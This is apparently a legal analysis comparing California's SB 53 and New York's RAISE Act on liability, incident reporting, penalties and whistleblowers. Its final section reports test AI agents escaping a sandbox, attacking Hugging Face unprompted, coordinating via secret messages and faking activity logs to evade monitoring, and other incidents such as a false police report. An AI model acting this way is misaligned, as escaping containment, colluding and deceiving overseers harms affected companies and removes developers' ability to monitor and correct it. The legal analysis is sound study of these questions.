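For documents and frameworks, that looks like strict liability. If Birch's framework requires two managers to approve each release and one of them forgets, Birch has violated the act, even if the mistake was honest. A developer might ask a court to read a requirement of carelessness into the act, but the argument would be difficult because the legislators wrote an excuse into the rule on statements but not into the rule on frameworks. They had also considered penalties based on knowledge and removed them.

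But a developer can write a fault requirement into its own framework. If Birch had promised only to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain both approvals, the state would have to show that Birch's efforts were unreasonable. SB 53 therefore lets a developer choose both which precautions to take and how much fault the state must prove.

The rule on statements is closer to negligence. Under section 22757.12(e), a materially false or misleading statement is lawful only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose Alder falsely announces that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, relying on a ten-question quiz that no competent chemist would trust. Alder's staff sincerely believe the announcement, but they had no reasonable basis for it, so the state can seek a penalty. If Alder had reached the same wrong conclusion after months of expert testing,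 it would have a good defence.

This is stricter than New York's first RAISE Act, which prohibited only knowing falsehoods, and only in or about the documents it required. SB 53 has neither limit, so an executive's careless claim about catastrophic risk in an interview could violate it. SB 53 therefore does require reasonable care in one respect, in what a company tells people about catastrophic risk. Alder could still comply by truthfully reporting that it gave the model a ten-question quiz and that the model failed.

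A weaker form of fault sits inside the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. The developer's activities must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
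- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Foreseeable" most naturally refers to what a sensible developer could have anticipated, so a company can't narrow the definition of catastrophic risk by declining to think about a danger. But the word also limits nearly everything else in the act, because the framework, the risk summaries and some of the incident reports all concern catastrophic risk. If a model causes a kind of disaster that nobody could have anticipated, the developer can argue that there was no catastrophic risk for its framework to address.

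The draft of 8 July defined the danger more broadly than the final text in some ways. It covered a model that helped a human hacker as well as one that attacked on its own, and it counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have covered a model that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year. Under the final text, the developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion. But the legislature also broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

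### Critical safety incidents and the 15-day clock

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The legislature narrowed three of them between July and September.

| Event | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains access to model weights, changes them or takes them without authority | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
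| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

In July the committee proposed adding a fifth, the first time a model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds. That would have given the state a warning before anyone was hurt, but it was not adopted.

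The change to the rule on stolen weights matters most. Under SB 53, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, unless it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Deception by a model is now the only incident that a developer must report when no harm has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) omits deception from its list of incidents, so readers might think that the act requires reports only after harm has occurred.

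The rule on catastrophic risk is unclear when an attack partly fails. For example, a poisoner might use a model's expert advice to release a nerve agent in a crowded station, but only 12 people fall ill because a ventilation system disperses it. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the definition requires more than 50 victims. The state could argue that the risk was of a much larger attack, that the attack happened, and that any harm from it counts. The state's reading better suits the purpose of incident reports, because near misses are among the most useful events for a safety agency to learn about.

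A frontier developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 lacks SB 1047's rule that the reporting deadline starts to run once a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company with poor monitoring may therefore discover little and have little to report. The attorney general could argue that a company "discovers" whatever its own alerts plainly show. When deciding whether a lawsuit was filed too late, California courts treat people as having discovered what they had reason to discover, but it is uncertain whether they would apply that idea to a reporting deadline.

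A coalition of trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. This objection is weak against the final text, which requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The developer may also amend the report later.

### Penalties and the lost tiers

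A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The penalty does not require proof that anyone was harmed, which makes it easier to obtain than SB 1047's. It is also far smaller, since SB 1047's penalty could reach 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation.

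The maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 17 hours of revenue for a company just above the $500 million annual threshold, and 26 minutes for a company with $20 billion a year. If Birch makes $50 million a week from its new model, skipping the last week of testing is profitable even if the attorney general is certain to find out and a court imposes the maximum. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the act does not explain how to count violations. Ten releases without a promised test would probably count as ten, while a framework that stays offline for ten days may count as only one.

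Section 22757.15 penalizes only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million of revenue must report incidents and avoid misleading statements but faces no penalty under that section if it doesn't. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so the attorney general might instead use California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice. That law might also help him get an injunction, which section 22757.15 doesn't mention.

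Some summaries of SB 53 still give a maximum penalty of $10 million for repeated knowing violations, a figure from a version that never became law. The draft of 8 July left the amounts blank but set a higher penalty for "willful or reckless" violations. A week later the committee replaced this with tiers that depended on whether the violation was knowing and whether it created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The amendments of 5 September replaced the tiers with a single limit.

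| Violation | Maximum in the July amendments | Maximum in the enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without a material risk | $10,000, and nothing if the developer fixed a first violation within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing, without a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
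| Knowing, with a material risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September and with the same title as the July analysis, lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and calls the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. It gives no separate reason for removing knowledge from the penalty rules. The drafters may have thought that "severity" would cover it, since a judge can hardly assess how serious a breach was without considering whether it was deliberate.

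Removing the penalty tiers only partly pleased the industry. It lowered the maximum penalty for the worst offenders but raised it a hundredfold for a company that innocently publishes a report late. The trade coalition objected to this increase, calling $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asking for 60 days to correct mistakes. Courts can still impose small penalties for small errors. Without the tiers, the state also no longer has to find out who at the company knew what, which is often the hardest part of such a case.

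### Whistleblowers and "reasonable cause to believe"

The state will often depend on insiders to learn of a breach. SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer, large or small, from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

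The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right. Suppose an engineer at Alder finds logs in which the model appears to be coaching a customer through a chemical synthesis. She sends them to the attorney general, and they turn out to come from a test. She is still protected if a sensible engineer with the same information would have drawn the same conclusion, but not if she merely guessed.

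Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, which employees can use if they have a good-faith belief. An honest but unreasonable worry meets that standard, though it would not protect an employee who took it to the state.

An employee can sue for retaliation herself and recover legal fees if she wins. If Alder dismisses the engineer, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Alder must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A redundancy list drawn up before her report might be enough, but a new complaint about her punctuality probably would not.

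The test needs its part about danger because SB 53 makes little else unlawful. An employee who thinks Alder's framework is far too weak has no violation to report as long as Alder follows it. The trade coalition objected that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective and that existing law already protected people who report illegal conduct. But selling a dangerous model under a weak framework may be legal, in which case existing law would not protect an employee who reported it. The act does help an employee whose company breaks its own framework, since that is now a violation of law.

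The July draft protected many more people, including contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and staff at outside risk-assessment firms. The September amendments dropped these groups. As the committee pointed out, outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) now have no protection under the act. Some of the people best placed to notice a poor safety test could therefore lose their contracts for reporting one.

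### Is disclosure enough?

Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through transparency. The bill's supporters had several reasons to prefer this approach besides Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

One reason for relying on developers' own frameworks was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies argued that the state should make companies reveal their approaches rather than impose technical standards, in a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Publishing the approaches would also produce evidence for better rules later. If five companies test whether their models can help someone make bioweapons and a sixth does not, legislators can ask why. The July analysis compared secrecy about AI risks to the tobacco industry's concealment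 of what it knew about smoking and cancer.

The leading companies already published safety plans, but they could stop whenever they liked. In a letter that the committee reprinted in September, Anthropic warned that without the bill, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to stop publishing or to break its promises quietly. This is a gain, although the law does more to stop companies from abandoning disclosure than from weakening their plans, which they may still do if they announce the change.

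Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for Congress. It objects that the law sets no minimum standard and that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not expressly entitle the attorney general to see it.

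The criticism about checking is hard to answer because the committee had made it too. In July it compared unaudited developers to students grading their own exams and wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". By September, the bill no longer required audits. The case for letting companies choose their own precautions is much stronger if someone independent confirms that they take them. The committee acknowledged that the auditing industry was immature, which was a reason to delay audits until 2030 but doesn't explain abandoning them.

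The group also points out that SB 53 does not require a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale to do anything about it. That is correct unless the company's framework promises action. The company could not lie about the danger, and a large developer would have to summarise any relevant assessment when it next deployed a new model, but the company could keep selling the old model.

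The trade coalition, by contrast, criticized the act for leaving out dangerous models from companies with little revenue. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that small companies can build influential models. This was a fair criticism of the revenue threshold. The legislators conceded in their findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, but chose to leave those companies out for now.

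Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as also saying that it "does a little, not enough". The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The earlier 37–0 vote shown at the top of the committee analyses was on a version without the transparency rules.

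Supporters who saw disclosure as a first step needed the legislature to revisit the subject once it could see from the frameworks what companies were doing. SB 53 requires only one regular review of its rules. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to consider whether the frameworks are any good.

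## The final RAISE Act: what New York removed, kept and added

S8828, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is formally an amendment, but it repeals every rule in the first RAISE Act and replaces them with a new article of the same number and name in the state's General Business Law. Most of the new article copies SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and the ten subjects that a framework must cover. New York's legislators kept the first act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its higher maximum penalty for repeat violations.

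### What the legislature removed

| | First RAISE Act | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Unlawful if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No rule |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones before deployment | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Misuse by another person | Counts only if it meets the three conditions on intervening actors | No separate conditions |
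| False statements | Unlawful if the developer knew | Unlawful unless in good faith and reasonable |
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with group revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes three changes: the revenue threshold, the lower penalties and the later starting date. It does not mention that the legislature also removed the ban on dangerous releases and the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. These two changes are the most important, because the removed provisions were the main rules that would have let a court find a developer's precautions inadequate by a standard other than the developer's own.

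Developers lost little when New York removed the clause on intervening human actors, even though the clause had protected them. Under the final act, a developer's activities need only threaten to contribute "materially" to a catastrophe, and misuse no longer has to be a "probable consequence" of those activities. Gluck calls this a broad standard, but it now affects only what a developer must assess, disclose and report.

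The revenue threshold benefits well-funded companies with little or no revenue. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion of its investors' money on training would have been subject to every duty in the first act. Under the final act, it needs no framework until its revenue, or that of the group it belongs to, exceeds the threshold.

New York also adopted California's narrow list of reportable incidents. The act's first version covered theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use of a model, according to National Law Review. Such an event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Under the final act, a developer must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

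New York also narrowed the definition of "deploy," which used to include a company's own use of a model and now means making the model available to a third party. A developer can therefore use an unreleased model for its own research without publishing a transparency report. New York did copy SB 53's separate rules on the risks of internal use.

### A stricter rule on statements

The first act prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements. Section 1421(4) of the final act omits that word and adopts SB 53's rule, which excuses such a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

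The manager who carelessly copied last year's sentence about chemical testing did not break the first act's rule. Under the final act, the company could owe a penalty despite her good faith, because a reasonable manager would have checked whether the company had cancelled the tests.

The new rule is also easier to enforce. The attorney general no longer needs internal messages showing what the manager knew, because the cancelled tests and the published sentence would provide most of the evidence. And because the act treats good faith and reasonableness as an exception, a court might require the developer to prove them.

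The rule now covers statements made anywhere, as SB 53's does. It is narrower in one respect than the first act's rule, which also prohibited knowing omissions. A company that says nothing about a danger now breaks the rule only if its silence makes something else it has said misleading.

New York thus dropped its rule about which models developers may release and became stricter about what they say. Alder, the company whose model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, might have broken the first version of the act by releasing it. Under the final act, Alder may sell the model as long as it follows its own framework, but it may not carelessly tell the public that the model is safe. Legislators probably ended up with this combination because they copied SB 53, not because they decided that careless statements deserved more punishment than careless releases.

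### A framework "in detail"

A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck thinks the two verbs probably mean the same thing, although "handles" may suggest practice more than policy.

The words "in detail" seem more important. Gounardes stressed them in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and California's legislators had dropped a similar phrase from SB 53. Alder's vague promise to consider chemical weapons may be enough under SB 53, but New York's attorney general could argue that Alder's framework is not a "compliant document" because the promise gives no detail about how Alder handles the risk.

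Alder could fix this without improving its testing, by explaining in detail that its team spends an afternoon on the question and gives the model a ten-question quiz. The requirement exposes weak precautions but does not prohibit them. It also means that careful developers can no longer protect themselves legally by keeping their frameworks vague.

### When the 72 hours begin

Under section 1422(3), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery and does not mention reasonable belief.

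In a hypothetical case, an engineer at Birch finds at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a model in ordinary use has switched off its monitoring software and falsified a log to hide this. Birch's review committee meets a week later and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. If the logs already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred when the engineer found them, Birch's report to New York was due at 9 a.m. on the first Thursday. In California, Birch could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee reached its conclusion, which would make the report due 22 days after the engineer found the logs.

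Birch might argue that the word "or" lets it choose between the two deadlines. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would let a company postpone the deadline by delaying its decision and would leave the words about reasonable belief with almost no effect. National Law Review advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

The trigger is partly objective and partly subjective. A court decides whether the facts justified the belief, regardless of what the company concluded. But the company must actually have learned those facts, so poor monitoring can still delay a report, as in California. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts, although courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs.

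New York also copied SB 53's 24-hour notice for imminent dangers. According to Infobae's account of the state's guidance, that notice does not replace the 72-hour report. The 72-hour report does not have to contain more than California requires.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the office that receives them must consider passing them to the attorney general. A developer that reports promptly may therefore give the state evidence that it broke its own framework. Some companies will be tempted to decide that they did not yet have enough facts to believe an incident had occurred, especially when a model behaves deceptively, because deception counts as an incident only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

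### Who can sue, and for how much

Section 1427 lets only the attorney general sue for the main penalties, and only against a large frontier developer. It covers the same four failures as SB 53 and, like SB 53, specifies no state of mind for any of them.

Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act sets no minimum, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million. If Birch released ten models without a test that its framework promised, and each release counted as a violation, it could owe up to $28 million in New York and $10 million in California. Under the first RAISE Act's limits, ten violations could have cost $280 million. The final act does not specify whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court judgment on an earlier one, and Birch would argue that it must.

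Section 1427 also omits the first act's injunctions, although Gluck's comparison still lists them. The attorney general may be able to seek one under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law instead, because the final RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. But section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent violations by a business, and releasing a dangerous model no longer violates the act by itself.

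A developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. This argument matters less than it did when the act prohibited dangerous releases, because no penalty under section 1427 depends on harm. Birch could use it to make its violation look less severe, but not to excuse a missing report.

Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Employees must rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers many independent contractors, whom California's legislators removed from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

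### Registration and daily penalties

New York added a registration duty that California lacks. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. For a public company the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or the model passes to a new owner.

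This is the only ban on deployment left in the act, and it depends on paperwork. The state has no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

After notice and a hearing, the office that administers the act can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information. It does not have to go to court or prove that the developer knew the information was false. A year's delay would cost $365,000, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But the attorney general could argue that a developer that does not file a statement has also failed to "transmit" a document, which would allow a further penalty of up to $1 million under section 1427. Infobae reported that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would act against companies that do not register.

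### Could regulators restore a duty of care?

Section 1429 authorises the same office to adopt implementing rules "as needed". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gave its agency no such broad power. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and the firm expects the department may want a similar role in AI. Another firm, Alston & Bird, reads the act as making the department responsible for setting model safety standards. On that reading, the department might require every framework to contain reasonable safeguards, which would restore by regulation much of what the legislature removed.

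It could rely on two passages that New York copied from SB 53: the definition of a framework, which arguably excludes protocols too weak to mitigate anything, and the legislative finding about "due care".

A court would probably not accept such a rule. The act's operative sections contain no duty of care for the department to implement, and the rest of section 1429 mentions only extra reporting and publication, such as information after an incident or copies of frameworks. New York's courts also limit how much policy an agency can make. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on such restrictions. A regulation requiring reasonable safeguards would be harder to defend than the smoking restrictions, because the legislature passed a similar rule and then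 repealed it.

Even if the rule survived, the department would have trouble enforcing it. Careless release is not one of the four failures that section 1427 penalises, so the department would have to make its standard a condition that a document must meet to comply.

Disclosure rules would be much safer. The department could define "in detail" so that a framework must name each test, the result that would stop a release and the person who decides. It could probably also require a developer to publish its reasons for omitting a common safeguard. A company might improve a short test rather than disclose how short it was, but a company that did not mind looking careless could comply with these rules without improving its tests.

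### Preparations for January 2027

The department's new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment on 21 September 2026, little more than three months before the act takes effect. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* identifies the appointee as Mark Gilman, formerly chief lawyer and head of compliance at Theta Lake. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff but has not said how many people DIGIT will employ.

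DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance says summaries of internal-use risks are due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

A new research centre at Binghamton University will give DIGIT scientific help in reviewing frameworks. Hochul launched the centre on the same day as the portal. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, but that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre may therefore notice that a framework is vague, but it will struggle to tell whether a developer followed it before a release.

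Attorney General Letitia James announced her AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit, part of her office's Economic Justice Division, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also handle chatbots, data security and digital scams, so it will have to divide its attention between frontier developers and many other targets. It was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September, James had urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Such tips may be her best source of evidence, since the act requires no outside audits.

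### Proposals to extend the act

At her September press conference, Hochul said the state would study whether to require a "kill switch", a way to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model. When a reporter asked whether she regretted the amendments to the first RAISE Act, she did not answer directly but said the legislature could strengthen the law in its next session, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*. Gounardes had by then introduced one bill to require yearly outside reviews and another to let the state set minimum standards for frameworks. The second bill would come closest to restoring a standard of care, because a developer could no longer comply by following a weak plan of its own.

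In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much broader bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so it would cover well-funded companies without products. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information.

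A senior officer would have to certify each company's filings, and the maximum penalties would become daily, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could then cost $90 million.

The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The first RAISE Act gave no agency such a power. Developers would probably object that "necessary" is as vague as "unreasonable risk" was. Hochul, who made a similar complaint about the first act, would have to decide whether to sign the bill.

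## California's law in its first year: incidents, audit laws and federal preemption

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's RAISE Act. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Supporters of these laws had warned about this kind of event since 2024, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

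The agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

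*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the break-in with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident and rules out three.

| Reportable event | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The damage was far below $1 billion |
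| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The result in the third row would have been different under the July 2025 draft, which also counted a loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and repair its systems, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the state.

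The fourth category covers deceptive techniques that a model uses to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit them.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation found, according to Mission Local, that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 refers to deceptive "techniques", which most naturally describes a method, and writing false entries in a log that the developer uses for monitoring is a deceptive method whatever the model's inner workings. On this reading, the statute applies even though OpenAI might object that deception requires an intention to deceive and that nobody can prove a model's intentions.

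KQED reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena interpret the exclusion more narrowly, and their interpretation fits the text better because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment. If the exclusion covered every safety test, developers would have nothing to report under this category from the tests in which they run their models with the fewest safeguards.

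The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove, as Arnold and Llerena argue. They point out that the attack did little financial damage and injured nobody, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions. The lack of damage should matter little, because this is the only category that doesn't require harm. The second point is more serious, because a court would need to compare the risk with some earlier level, and SB 53 does not specify one.

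The state's best argument would rest on the word "demonstrates", which suggests that the event must show that the risk is higher than people had believed. Before July, a developer might have assumed that a sealed environment and routine monitoring would contain its agents. Afterwards, OpenAI knew that hundreds of its agents could coordinate, falsify logs and attack an outside company for days before its staff understood what was happening. Agents that can do this to Hugging Face might do the same to a power company. The argument is reasonable, but a court might still want a more specific account of how an attack like this could cause 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

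The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The outside investigators had not yet published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. But in a statement that Mission Local published on 9 September, his office still said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A court would not have to accept the office's opinion, but it would be awkward for the attorney general to seek a penalty for failing to file a report that the office considers unnecessary.

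OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it filed a report under SB 53 anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

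If OpenAI did owe a report, it was due within 15 days of the company discovering the incident. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, so the deadline was 5 August at the latest. It may have been earlier, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI could argue that a company has not "discovered" an incident if its staff saw the signs but misunderstood them. That argument would be weaker under New York's rule, where the 72 hours start once a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

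### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt, and that describes the agents' conduct well. But the incident also had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk as it can under SB 53.

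SB 1047's duty of care would have been only partly useful. Developers would have had to assess a model and install safeguards before using it for anything beyond training, legal compliance and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The attorney general would have had to argue that testing models that could hack, with their filters off and in a poorly contained environment, was not a reasonable evaluation, or rely on the duties that began before training, such as cybersecurity and the ability to shut a model down. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weakness beforehand.

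SB 53 does address internal use. It requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of any risk assessments, under a provision quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The word "any" weakens this requirement. Arnold and Llerena observe of reporting duties in general that a company that must report only what it assesses has a reason to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessment.

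Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to the break-in, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists others from several companies, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that a model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Since none of these is known to have injured anyone, a developer would have to report them only if they involved both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

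### Complaints and lawsuits

A news search on 4 December 2026 found no reports of penalties under SB 53. The search was not exhaustive, and an investigation can remain confidential for a long time.

The clearest public accusation that a developer had broken its own framework came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk, but according to the Midas Project it did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification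 in the safety report it had published with the model. The state Justice Department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 specifies no state of mind for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that it misread its own document in good faith. But a court would first have to decide what the document required. In contract cases, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. Courts also tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly, and OpenAI would ask for the same treatment here. If it succeeded, a company could avoid the strict rule by writing vague promises. The legislature created that incentive when it dropped the requirement of "specific detail".

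OpenAI had a good reason to call this a clarification rather than a change. SB 53 would have required the company to publish a justification if the clarification materially reduced what the framework required, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

Bonta's suit of 16 November is the state's main response to the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble SB 53 violations, including that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. To use SB 53, the state would have to show that those policies were part of the published framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance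 with the framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers a wider range of misleading statements and does not require a critical safety incident.

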